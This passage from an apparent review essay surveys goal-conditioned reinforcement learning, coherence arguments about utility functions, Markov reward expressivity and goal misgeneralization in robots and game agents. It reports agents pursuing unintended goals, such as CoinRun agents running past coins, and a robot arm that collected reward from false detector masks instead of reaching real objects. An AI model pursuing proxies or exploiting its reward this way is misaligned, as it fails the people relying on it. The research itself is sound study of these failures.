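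The estimator's mistakes are worst when the goal is out of view, so the researchers trained the policy on distances with similar errors. It succeeded in 58.7% of attempts in one set of simulated buildings, compared with 4.9% when trained with generic errors. On a physical robot it succeeded in 22 of 25 attempts, compared with 15 of 25 for a method that learns vision and movement together and had done better in simulation. This is a strong result, but the figures aren't comparable with those of Guerrier and colleagues because the robots, buildings and success tests differ. Some of the failures involved goal pictures that fitted several places, or views that only looked like the goal.

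### Replacing the picture with a mask

Pictures also work poorly as goals when the target is an object. In *Versatile and Generalizable Manipulation via Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Grounded Object Detection* (2025), a simulated arm given a picture of the target object grasped 62% of familiar objects but only 28% of new ones. An arm given a mask instead grasped 89% of familiar objects and about 90% of new ones. The evaluation apparently counted contact with a single side of the gripper as a grasp, which is lenient.

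A mask is an extra image layer that marks the target's position in the camera view and is blank everywhere else. It leaves out the object's colour and shape, so an arm that can reach a marked apple can probably reach a marked bottle. A mask also removes the need for a photo of the goal, because detection software can find the object from a description and redraw the mask at every step.

*Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Shahriar, Wang and colleagues, 2025; Reinforcement Learning Conference 2026) compared masks with four other kinds of goal. Each training scene had three to five objects on a table, and the program picked one at random as the target. If the test scenes were similar, an arm that ignored its goal would reach the right object only about a quarter of the time. Over 5,500 simulated trials, arms given masks came within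 10 cm of the target 99.9% of the time, for both the 15 training objects and 5 new ones. Arms given the target's exact coordinates did so about 99% of the time, so the main advantage of masks is that a real robot doesn't need those coordinates.

A policy trained in simulation also worked on a physical arm, where it had to come within 15 cm of the target. It succeeded in 96% of 25 trials with familiar objects and in 92% with each of two sets of new objects.

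The mask only selects an object to approach. It can't specify the handle of a cup rather than its middle, or what to do with the cup afterwards. In another experiment, an arm learned to lift the marked object, but lifting was part of the training reward, so a user couldn't have asked for a different action.

The mask also depends on the detection software. When a physical arm learned from scratch, its reward was 2/(1 + e^(−10x)) − 1, where x is the share of the camera image that the mask filled. A mask filling 1% of the image gave a reward of 0.05, and one filling 5% gave 0.24. The camera was near the gripper, so the mask normally grew as the arm approached the target. With one detector, Detic, the arm learned to reach its targets in 60,000 steps. Another, Grounding DINO, often marked things that weren't the target, and the arm learned to collect reward from these false masks and missed the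 real objects.

### Pictures of a finished job

A mask can't specify an arrangement, such as a word written on a whiteboard. *Act2Goal* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the picture as the goal and uses a video-generating network to predict how the scene will look at several moments on the way to it. The predicted moments are close together at first and farther apart later, which gives the robot detailed guidance for its next movements and an outline of the rest. A second network turns the predictions into movements. The system learned by imitating demonstrations.

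On a physical robot, people judged 40 attempts in each setting. The success rates below are in per cent, and the last column shows the best of three other methods:

| Task | Familiar versions | New versions | New versions, best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a word on a whiteboard | 93 | 90 | 20 |
| Arranging desserts on a plate | 75 | 48 | 5 |
| Inserting an object into a hole or holder | 45 | 30 | 0 |

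The whiteboard experiments come close to changing only the goal. The whiteboard presumably looked much the same before each attempt, so the robot could tell which word to write only from the goal picture. The demonstrations covered 200 words, and the robot wrote new words almost as reliably. The insertion results are weaker evidence because the robot could infer the task from seeing a bottle next to a cup holder, even without the goal picture.

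The spacing of the predictions mattered most for long tasks. Without it, success on new words of seven or more letters fell from 88% to 0%.

The robot accepts any picture as a goal, but it can't necessarily produce what the picture shows. Its first attempts at a drawing unlike writing were poor, but they improved over about 15 minutes of further training, in which the robot imitated its own relabelled attempts. The same procedure raised success at the new insertion task from 30% to 90%. These gains came from changing the network's weights, not from changing the goal.

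In the simulated tests, the researchers took the goal pictures from runs that had succeeded in the same scene. A user with a new request has no such run and would have to arrange the objects by hand, photograph them and put everything back, or make the picture in some other way.

*Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (Duan, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) removed this step by training a goal predictor on 10 to 20 demonstrations per task. The predictor P uses the current state s to estimate the state in which a demonstration would end, and the policy π(a | s, P(s)) pursues that estimate. In simulated tests on 100 new starting arrangements per task, the method learned faster and reached higher final success rates on most tasks than other ways of using demonstrations.

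The predictor makes the agent somewhat harder to redirect, because the goal comes from the demonstrations and not from the user. It also minimises squared error, so it can predict goals that nobody wants. If half of the demonstrations put a cube on the left shelf and half on the right, and nothing at the start indicates which, the prediction with the lowest expected error is halfway between the shelves. A user could still bypass the predictor and supply a goal directly, since the policy underneath is an ordinary goal-conditioned one.

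### Planning towards a picture

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a different way to use a goal picture, in which the robot has a model of what its movements do and searches for suitable ones:

1. Encode the current camera view and the goal picture as lists of numbers.
2. Sample many possible movements and predict the encoded view that each would lead to.
3. Keep those whose predictions are closest to the encoded goal, sample new movements around them and repeat.
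4. Carry out the best movement, look again and start over.

The goal plays no part in training the model, so a designer could in principle change more at run time than with a trained policy. For example, the search could also penalise movements that bring the arm near a glass, if the encoding includes the glass's position.

The researchers tested this on arms in two laboratories that were absent from the training data, with 10 trials per task in each. They compared it with Octo, a policy that they had also trained to pursue goal pictures. Success rates are in per cent:

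| Task | Planning with V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100 | 100 |
| Grasp a cup | 65 | 15 |
| Grasp a box | 25 | 0 |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80 | 15 |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65 | 10 |

Planning handled objects much better than Octo, but it took 16 seconds per movement, and the researchers had to try several camera positions to find one that worked well. For picking up and placing an object, they also supplied two extra pictures, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. They did this because the planner looks only a short way ahead, and the arm first has to move away from the destination to fetch the object.

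### Changing the target midway

A user may also want to change the target while the agent is moving. If the policy depends only on the current state and the goal, this has the same effect as starting a new episode from the agent's current state. The change works if the agent can reach the new goal from there. Hindsight relabelling gives the agent some practice at this, because it attaches new goals to states in the middle of an episode.

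Many real systems react less directly to a new target. The robot that writes on whiteboards carries out 50 movements between predictions, so a new target picture would have no effect until the next prediction. The navigation policy of Milikic and colleagues has a memory, so traces of the old target might still influence it after a change.

Shahriar and colleagues moved a plastic banana across a table while an arm was reaching for it. The arm followed, although it had trained only on stationary objects. Li and colleagues commanded a physical humanoid to take a shuffled series of poses chosen at random from their data. It moved smoothly from each pose to the next and settled close to the target, even when the exact pose was impossible. Neither paper gives a success rate for these demonstrations. The planner's pick-and-place trials do have success rates. In those trials, the arm switched to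 a new goal picture after 4 movements and again after 14, but each picture showed the next step of the same task. A harder test would be to change the final picture while the arm is carrying the cup, so that it shows the cup somewhere else.

| Work | Same scene, different goals | Goal changed midway |
|---|---|---|
| Object masks | Nearly, with a random target among several objects | Yes, an arm followed a moving object, without a success rate |
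| Act2Goal | Nearly, with different words on a whiteboard | No |
| V-JEPA 2 | Partly, with a few different positions to reach | Yes, on a fixed schedule within one job |
| BFM-Zero | Partly, with different poses from varying starts | Yes, with shuffled poses, without a success rate |
| Navigation tests by Guerrier and colleagues | No, each route had one destination | Only to the next picture on the route |
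| Goal prediction from demonstrations | No, the agent infers the goal from the scene | No |

None of these papers appears to report how often each outcome followed each command from one fixed state, as in the kitchen example. This would be easy to test in a simulator, which can restore a state exactly and run every goal from it. On a physical robot, someone has to put everything back by hand, and it would take more trials to average out small differences between starts.

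## Is this the clearest real case of a goal over states?

Discussions of the risks of advanced AI often describe an agent as maximising a *utility function*, a rule that assigns a number to each possible outcome. The agent takes the action with the highest average number, weighted by the probability of each outcome. *Coherence arguments* support this picture by showing that if an agent's choices fit no utility function, some other strategy would never do worse and would do better in at least one situation. A very intelligent agent should correct such mistakes, so it seems to follow that it will have and pursue goals.

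Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, disputes that last step in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. His objection depends on what counts as an outcome. A *state-domain goal*, such as "the box is on the blue spot", depends only on which state the world is in, while a *history-domain goal*, such as "the box got to the blue spot without touching the red one", depends on what happened along the way.

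### Any behaviour maximises something

Shah's construction starts from any rule for choosing actions, however silly. Let h be everything that has happened so far, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the rule picks action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

An agent that follows the rule gets the maximum score of 1 at every step, so it is a perfect utility maximiser. This is true of a robot that constantly twitches and of an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A". Neither seems to have a goal in the ordinary sense, and nobody can exploit either of them.

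The construction needs a small change when actions affect how long an episode lasts. Suppose a robot beside a pit follows the rule "step into the pit if it is next to you, otherwise stand still". It scores 1 and the episode ends. If it stepped away instead, it would lose one point but then score 1 at every later step for standing still. Giving no points after the first deviation from the rule fixes this.

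A robot in a corridor that can go left or right at each step has 32 possible sequences of five moves. If utility functions are defined over histories, each sequence is the best one under some utility function. An observer who knows only that the robot maximises such a function therefore can't predict anything about what it will do.

State-domain goals can restrict behaviour. If the target is five cells to the right and the robot should get there as soon as possible, only one of the 32 sequences is best. If the robot can also stand still, pacing between cells 3 and 4 forever isn't the best way to spend time at any single cell, because standing on either one would give twice as much time there. Pacing is optimal if the goal accepts both cells, and any behaviour is optimal if the goal accepts every cell. So a state-domain goal restricts behaviour only if it excludes some states that the agent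 could end up in.

Shah agrees that utility functions over momentary states are more interesting than those over histories. But he sees no reason to assume that an AI system will have one, and he adds that such functions can't capture everything people care about.

### Two replies

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that any behaviour fits some utility function but argues that coherence still matters because it can make some behaviour more likely without making any impossible. Coherence applies to an agent's internal preferences as well as its actions.

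Her example is an assistant that buys you a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades it for $2 more to get morning classes, then saves $1 by agreeing that you'll come only in the evenings. The membership now costs $6 a week, and its only advantage over the $5 one is morning classes you can't attend. An observer could suppose that the assistant just likes agreeing to things. But if it prefers you to have more money, it and the people who built it have a reason to correct this. Grace expects such corrections to make agents less wasteful and so better at steering towards particular outcomes. She doesn't claim to know how strong this pressure is, and points out that humans are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years.

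This reply needs some way to identify an agent's preferences apart from its behaviour. Grace compares two parked cars, one with a contented couple inside and one with a couple who can't agree where to go. The cars behave identically for now, but the difference inside them matters later. She admits it isn't clear which parts of a machine would count as preferences.

Another reply is that a system is goal-directed if the shortest accurate way to predict its behaviour is to describe a goal and work out how to achieve it. The twitching robot fails this test because a program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts its behaviour as well as any model of its supposed desires. A chess program passes because asking which move would help it win is much easier than tracing its calculations by hand. But the answer depends partly on the observer. Someone who knows little about computers may best predict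 a laptop's behaviour by imagining that it wants things, but that doesn't make laptops dangerous.

### Why a target coordinate looks like a clear case

A goal-conditioned agent avoids much of this dispute. Its target is a few numbers in its input, so nobody has to infer a goal from behaviour or find it in the weights. Anyone who can measure the box's position can apply the success test to a single state. A user can change the target without changing anything else. Shah himself expects an agent that maximises an explicitly represented utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because such a function has to be fairly simple. "The box is within 7 cm of these coordinates" is a very simple one.

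Knowing the target also makes the agent easier to predict. If the agent is competent, the prediction "it will move the box to g" holds for thousands of possible targets. But the humanoid that HIQL controlled in OGBench's giant maze failed to reach its target 88% of the time, so a similar prediction would usually have been wrong.

However, it isn't obvious that these agents have state-domain goals in a strict sense. The corridor example shows three problems.

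### The same final state, a different return

Suppose again that the target is 5 steps away and γ = 0.9. The robot can set off at once or wait first, and the episode ends when it arrives.

| What the robot does | Final state | Return with 1 on arrival | Return with −1 per step until arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks at once | target | 0.656 | −3.44 |
| Waits 1 step, then walks | target | 0.590 | −4.10 |
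| Waits 5 steps, then walks | target | 0.387 | −6.13 |

All three histories end in the same state, so they would score the same under a goal that depended only on the final state. Their returns differ, so the agent learns to maximise a function of its history.

The obvious defence is that the reward at each step still depends on one state, and history enters only because the rewards are discounted and added up. That is a much narrower kind of history-dependence than Shah's construction allows, but it can have odd effects. Suppose an episode lasts ten steps and doesn't end on arrival. One robot is on the target for the first five steps and away for the last five, and another does the reverse. With a reward of 1 per step on the target, the first robot's return is 4.10 and the second's is 2.42. The first robot would fail a success test applied at the end, like the one Andrychowicz and colleagues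 used for their robot arm, and the second would pass.

If designers removed the discount and scored the agent on the long-run share of time it spends at the target, the agent would have no reason to set off now rather than later, as in Sutton and Barto's maze puzzle. In practice, getting an agent to move seems to require an objective that depends somewhat on timing.

Another option is to give the goal a deadline, so that the robot must be on the target at step 50 but can arrive at any time up to then. But the robot's position alone doesn't show whether it is step 50, so the state has to include the time step.

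### Passing through

"The robot has visited the target" is a history-domain goal because the robot may have reached the target and then left, so its current cell isn't enough to determine whether the goal has been met. Designers usually turn it into a state-domain goal by ending the episode on arrival, so that the robot's final cell is the target if and only if it got there.

The mathematics behind this trick comes from work on the *reward hypothesis*, the claim that maximising the expected total of a reward signal captures everything people mean by goals and purposes. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals it covers. They describe a goal as a set of preferences over histories, and over gambles between histories. If the preferences meet four standard conditions of rationality, there is a utility function u over histories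 that represents them. Paying the agent the change in utility at each step then gives a reward:

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

Here t is the latest step and h is everything before it. This reward can depend on all of h, so the agent or its designer may need a perfect memory to compute it. Reinforcement learning normally uses a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the latest step.

Bowling and colleagues prove that a goal has a Markov reward exactly when it also meets a fifth condition. For each possible step t, there must be a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for any two histories A and B,

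u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) · [ u(A) − u(B) ]

Putting the same step in front of two histories must scale the difference between them by a fixed factor, which acts as a discount and can vary from step to step.

If the goal is to visit the target at some point, u is 1 for histories that include the target and 0 for the rest. Adding an ordinary cell to the start of two histories doesn't change their values, so that cell's γ is 1. Adding the target to the start makes both histories worth 1, so the difference between them disappears and the target's γ is 0. The goal therefore has a Markov reward, which is 1 at the target, with all later rewards discounted to 0. This discounting has the same effect as ending the episode at the target.

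The goal of visiting the target and then returning to cell 1 has no Markov reward. Suppose the robot is at cell 1 in history A and at cell 2 in history B. Neither history includes a visit to the target, so both are worth 0. If a visit to the target is added to the start of each, A becomes worth 1 while B is still worth 0, and no factor can turn the original difference of 0 into a difference of 1. This goal is the corridor version of lifting a box and putting it back, which the three-number goal in the previous section couldn't express either.

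Even where the trick works, it works partly because of how the episode is defined. The physical robot is still there after the episode ends, and it may be rolling past the target or falling over.

### Keeping a log

The return trip becomes an ordinary state-domain goal if the state also records whether the robot has been to the target. Each state is then a pair, the robot's cell and a yes/no record, and the goal is to be in cell 1 with the record set to "yes". The enlarged state alone shows whether the robot has succeeded.

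The same method works for every history-domain goal. If the state includes a complete log of the past, each history has its own state, so a goal over histories is by definition a goal over states. Shah's utility function then becomes a state-domain goal, and his objection applies again in full. But the number of states becomes huge. With three actions, a corridor of ten cells has about 3.5 billion possible logs after 20 steps.

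Researchers often deliberately add a short record of past events to the state. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2019) gives the example of a robot that should bring coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and hasn't received it yet. If the state records only current requests and deliveries, the reward depends on history. Adding a record of unserved requests would fix this. *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017) automates the process. A designer writes the desired sequence of events as a logical formula, and the method builds the smallest equivalent decision process with an enlarged state. In *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (2020), the agent learns what to record from experience. The paper argues that history-dependent tasks may be the norm in practice, because people tend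 to describe a task as a series of milestones.

Whether a goal is over states or over histories depends on how the state is described. A reasonable choice is the smallest description that is enough to predict what happens next. In the corridor, the robot's current cell and its action are enough to predict its next cell, and a record of where it has been adds nothing. By this standard, "be at cell 9" is a goal over states, and "go to cell 9 and come back" is a goal over histories.

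The standard works well for a simulated corridor, but less well for a kitchen. The person who asked for coffee remembers asking, so any description good enough to predict that person's behaviour already includes the request. The more of the world a description covers, the more traces of the past it contains. The choice of description also affects the formal arguments about power-seeking discussed later, because they depend on which states an agent can reach from its current one.

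### What a reward on states leaves out

If state-domain goals restrict behaviour, some tasks should be impossible to express with any reward on states. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that such tasks exist. Their rewards can depend on the current state, the action and the next state, but not on earlier history. One kind of task they consider is a set of acceptable policies. A reward expresses the task if every acceptable policy does equally well and every other policy does worse.

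Their simplest example is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, where any direction is acceptable. The state is its position (x, y), and it may start in any cell. If "always go right" is an optimal policy, going right must be optimal in every cell, and the same is true for left, up and down. Every action is then optimal in every cell, so a robot that wanders at random does as well as one that goes straight, and the reward doesn't express the task. Adding the robot's previous direction to the state would solve the problem.

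Abel and colleagues also checked how common such tasks are. They generated small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly all settings, some of the sets had no suitable reward. Sets were less likely to have one when their policies were less alike. For any finite environment, an efficient algorithm can find a suitable reward or determine that none exists.

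One of the stranger inexpressible tasks asks for a particular action in a state that the agent never visits. No reward can express it, because no reward can distinguish policies that behave identically in practice. Bowling and colleagues consider this a defect in how the task defines a goal, since preferences over histories could never produce such a task.

A target state can also leave out things people want that a Markov reward could include. In a standard grid problem, one cell is the goal, another is on fire, and the robot slips sideways 35% of the time. "Reach the goal" doesn't distinguish between failing by walking into the fire and failing by standing still forever. Abel and colleagues defined a set of two extremely cautious policies that, in the cells next to the fire, take a safe action at right angles to the direction they need to go and rely on slipping to make progress. Learning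 from a reward designed for that set quickly produced one of these policies. The usual reward, +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, led to slightly different behaviour.

Other things people want don't fit any utility function, even one over histories. Suppose a delivery robot should be as fast as possible while colliding on at most 5% of trips on average. Route A has a 4% chance of a collision, and route B is faster but has a 6% chance. The robot should take A, because B exceeds the limit. Now suppose there is a 50% chance the trip will be cancelled, in which case no collision can happen. The risks fall to 2% and 3%, both within the limit, so the robot should plan to take B. An expected-utility maximiser can't reverse its choice this way, because the possible cancellation adds the same amount to the expected utility of both routes. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* uses a small example like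 this to show that goals with such constraints can violate the standard rationality conditions.

*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that giving the agent a list of rewards, instead of a single number, can capture any set of deterministic policies. Bowling and colleagues reply that this extra power always requires breaking at least one rationality condition. People disagree about whether that is a problem for the list or for the conditions. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) emphasises that a single reward rules out goals that people can't compare with each other or measure on a common scale.

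### Pictures and partial targets

The corridor robot's goal is its complete state, but most real goals aren't like this. A robot given a photograph as its goal has a goal over observations. If the camera image depends only on the current state, then matching the photograph is still a state-domain goal, because a particular set of states satisfies it. That set may be the wrong one, since holding a print of the finished scene in front of the lens would also satisfy the goal, whatever the table looks like.

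The three-number target for a box is also a set of states, so it fits the definition of a state-domain goal, but it is a very simple one. In theoretical arguments, a utility function can usually give each state its own value. In a ten-cell corridor, there are 10 goals of the form "be in this cell", 1,024 ways to divide the cells into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and more than 3.6 million ways to rank them from best to worst. Target states are easy to understand, but they are a poor sample of the possible goals over states because they are a tiny and unusually simple part of them.

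### Planners, thermostats and chess programs

Goal-conditioned agents aren't the only systems whose goals seem to be states.

| System | Where is the target? | Does one state settle success? | Can a user change it? | Does timing affect the score? | Can it get round an obstacle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route planner | In its input | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the length of the route | Yes, if the map shows the obstacle |
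| Thermostat | On its dial | Yes | Yes | It keeps no score | No |
| Chess program trained to win | In the rules and its training | Mostly, if the state includes some history | No | No, if there is no discount | Yes |
| Goal-conditioned agent | In its input | Yes, unless it only has to pass through | Yes, within its goal space | Usually | Sometimes |

A route planner is the strongest rival example. It receives a map, a start and a destination, and standard algorithms provably find the shortest route. The test for reaching the destination is written into its program, so there is no doubt about whether training gave it the right goal. Its score depends on route length, as a goal-conditioned agent's does. Kaelbling's table of distances for every state and goal is also what a shortest-path algorithm would calculate from a perfect map. However, a planner may only find the route and leave the driving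 to a person. If a robot follows the plan and replans when blocked, the combination is an agent with a target state, and it is more transparent than any trained network.

A thermostat also has an explicit target that anyone can check and change. It even keeps the room at that target, which many goal-conditioned agents don't do. But if someone opens a window, the thermostat keeps heating, because it has no estimate of what its actions lead to and no alternative to try. Shah uses thermostats and rocks to show that a loose definition of preferences easily covers everything. An explicit target therefore isn't enough to make something a clear case of having a goal. A goal-conditioned agent with a learned value function can also find that it has to move away from its target to get around a wall, though it may fail in practice.

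Chess programs do better on timing, because a program that learns only from wins, draws and losses, without a discount, gets the same return for winning in 30 moves as in 300. Checkmate depends only on the position and whose turn it is. But a player can claim a draw when a position occurs for the third time, and a king can castle only if it hasn't moved before. So programs store some history along with the board, as the corridor robot does with its note. In Go under Japanese rules, captured stones count towards the score, so the final board alone doesn't determine the winner. Both games have an enormous number of winning positions, and a user can't ask a program that has learned to win to reach a particular position instead.

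Goal-conditioned agents are probably the clearest case among systems that learn their behaviour, carry it out themselves and accept a new target without retraining. The best example among them is an agent that has to reach a position in a simple simulated world and stay there. Agents are less clear examples if their goals are photographs or if they only have to touch the target once. Outside this group, a robot that follows a shortest-path planner is the clearest case if "clearest" means that the goal is explicit and the system is unmistakably aiming at it. A game program is closer if it means that the score depends only on the outcome.

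Even the best example concerns the goal that designers specify, which the trained network may not pursue. Designers also chose to give these agents target states, so the agents are little evidence against Shah's doubt that capable systems will have such goals by default.

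## Does the trained network pursue the state it is given?

An agent's designers specify its goal as a target state in its input and use that target to compute the reward, but the trained network may tend to bring about something else. The walking agents described earlier often matched only the floor position of their target pose, so they appeared to pursue a simpler goal than the one specified.

### What reward does to a network

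In *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that reward shapes an agent without necessarily becoming its aim. He limits the claim to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment. These methods adjust the policy directly, making an action more likely in similar situations if it led to more reward than expected and less likely if it led to less. In Turner's account, each adjustment strengthens or weakens whatever computation produced the action, and this doesn't require the network to represent reward, let alone seek it.

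One of Turner's examples is a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The rewarded actions came from recognising rubbish and picking it up, so training strengthens those abilities. The robot has never acted in order to get the button pressed, so Turner sees no reason why it would seize the button if it later learned what the button does. He reserves the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward.

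An obvious objection is that training selects for networks that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in every training maze is the only red object, training favours reaching red objects as much as reaching the goal. This is a good reply, but it also weakens the assumption that the network has learned the goal its designers intended.

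Other objections concern how far the claim extends. A planner such as V-JEPA 2 does optimise its score when it chooses a movement. Language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, and Turner has since accepted that this undermines one of his original arguments. The essay *two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics* grants that agents typically don't learn to pursue reward as such, but argues that reward is still an optimisation target in another sense. An agent that keeps learning has to weigh a known good state against the chance of finding a better one, and the essay argues that this requires a common measure of success.

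These disputes matter less for most goal-conditioned agents. Contrastive RL uses no reward signal, and a trained robot arm with fixed weights receives only a state and a target. The more important question is whether the arm pursues the target or something that merely accompanied the target in training.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this failure. Its best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for collecting a coin. In training, the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The levels varied in every other respect, so the agent couldn't succeed by memorising a route. At test time, the researchers put the coin in random places.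 The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin.

The success rate alone doesn't show whether an agent pursues the state it is given. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similarly trained agent collected the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%, because a character that runs through a level often touches the coin on the way. The trained agent ran straight past coins that it didn't happen to touch.

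"Go right" and "go to the wall" would both explain this behaviour. To test which was right, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran through it every time. Yet the value network that had guided the policy's training gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to those estimates. The agent's two networks had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, and someone who inspected only the value network would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

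More varied training helped. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's pursuit of it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level later collected coins placed anywhere. The effect was weaker in a maze, where Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner, then enlarged the region in which the cheese could appear. The agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, even though location no longer reliably led to the cheese.

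An agent may follow one visible feature of its goal over another. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced the result and traced it to the colour channel the agent used to detect the goal. The agent's use of that channel was arbitrary because the reward didn't distinguish between channels.

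### Predicting what an agent will pursue

If the reward doesn't determine which goal a network learns, the network's training history may help predict it. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* tests this with small agents that see an image of an 8 × 8 maze. The agents receive a reward of 1 for reaching a particular object and −0.1 for each step that doesn't reach it. The objects came in three colours and four shapes. The researchers trained 12 agents on one object each, then continued training copies of them on a second object, which gave 108 agents. They trained another 190 with a distracting object in the maze.

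They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They tested all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some with colours or shapes that had never been goals, and ran 100 episodes per pair. Nothing in training had determined how an agent should choose, but its choices were consistent enough for the researchers to give each object a score for that agent, like a chess rating, and predict which of two objects it would reach more often. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time on pairs that they had left out when calculating the scores.

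Shape influenced these agents more than colour did, the opposite of the earlier result with the gem. The agents were also still somewhat attracted to features of the first goal after training on the second. When the two goals shared a feature, that feature became more attractive and the new feature gained less attraction.

A simple model reproduces these effects. It assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, and that training raises the features of the current goal until the goal's value reaches a fixed level. Suppose that level is 4, all features start at 0 and they learn equally fast:

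| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Red diamond only | 2 | 0 | 2 |

If black is worth nothing, a black cross is worth 2 after the second stage and a black diamond is worth 1. The agent would choose the cross about 73% of the time, although its most recent goal was a diamond. The diamond shape gained only 1 instead of 2 because red already supplied half of the value that the red diamond needed. The full model also lets features be learned at different speeds and affect one another. It uses 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents, and a version fitted only to single-stage training predicted the two-stage results well.

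However, a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences. The researchers also used one kind of network, one learning algorithm and one training run per agent. Their results show that misdirected goals can be predictable, at least in simple mazes.

### Does an explicit target prevent this?

None of these agents received its goal as an input. The CoinRun agent saw a coin, but its input didn't identify the coin as the goal, and the same behaviour always earned the reward. Varying the target prevents the simplest version of the CoinRun failure, because a goal-conditioned agent that always went to the same place would fail on most of its training targets. But the network can still interpret the target in an unintended way.

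Suppose all the recorded trips to the printer began to its left. A policy could learn that "printer" means "go right" and reproduce the recordings perfectly, but a robot that started on the other side would drive away from the printer because the policy treats the goal as a direction rather than a place. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (2024) points out that in some datasets the goal alone is enough to predict the right action, and in others the current state alone is. A policy needs to use both inputs to travel between states that never appeared together in the data.

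Unrecorded information can cause a related problem. Suppose doctors give a mild drug to patients who look likely to recover, but the data don't record how the patients looked. A policy trained on these records with "recovered" as its goal may give everyone the mild drug. Malenica and Murphy (2023) show in *Causality in Goal Conditioned RL* that goal-conditioned training can produce poor policies when the data have certain causal structures, and consider this a particular concern in healthcare.

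Few experiments mix explicit goals with other possible ones. Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, built a simple environment in which a user could specify some goals through the input but not others. The agents generally pursued a mixture of goals, often for no apparent reason. Dorn and colleagues suggest that subtle features of the environment act as an unintended goal input.

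Robots that take their goal as a sentence provide more evidence. They run on vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. In *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026), researchers applied the same-scene test described earlier to four of these models in simulation and to two of the four in six real scenes. They changed the instruction to request a different valid object in the same scene, but the robots mostly still handled the original object, often skilfully.

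*VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) describes an even simpler test, in which the instruction is empty. All six models started to act in all 200 episodes. One model rarely completed any task, but its gripper touched the stove first in 198 of the 200 episodes.

*InstructMove* (2026) reports more encouraging results from 100 scenes containing unfamiliar objects, where the instruction was changed to name a different visible object. The model π0.5 lifted the newly named object 53% of the time, compared with 48% for the original object under the original instruction, so the instruction did control which object it chose. But the robot also often grasped something when the instruction named no valid target, so the instruction didn't fully control whether it grasped at all.

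A robot can also respond to an instruction without pursuing the outcome it describes. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) reports that an instruction can trigger a familiar movement even when that movement no longer achieves the task. This is like the delivery robot that goes right whenever the goal is the printer.

These robots learned from demonstrations in scenes that often made the task obvious, while many goal-conditioned agents, such as an arm given a target coordinate, practise with random targets from the same starting positions. Random targets make it much harder to guess the goal from the scene, but they don't help when the recordings connect each target with one route, or when the agent can pass the success test by matching only part of the target. Whether the network pursues the given state therefore depends on how training varied the current state and the target.

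### What can competence at many goals show?

If an agent can achieve many different goals, its behaviour must contain a lot of information about its environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) make this claim precise in *General agents contain world models*. They assume that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its rules don't change, that every state can be reached from every other, and that the agent sees the full state.

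Their goals are more complex than a single target state. A basic goal is to be in some state or take some action now, at the next step or eventually. An agent may have to achieve several basic goals in order, and it may have a choice between such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot could either carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer and report the fault. The number of goals in the longest sequence is the *depth*, n.

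The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal ψ up to depth n, its chance of success must satisfy

P(success at ψ) ≥ (1 − δ) · (best possible chance of success at ψ)

where δ is the permitted failure rate compared with the best policy. If the best policy succeeds half the time and δ = 0.2, the agent has to succeed at least 40% of the time.

Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can query such a policy can work out the environment's transition probabilities from the policy's choices. They give the agent a choice between two incompatible goals, and its action indicates which one is easier to achieve.

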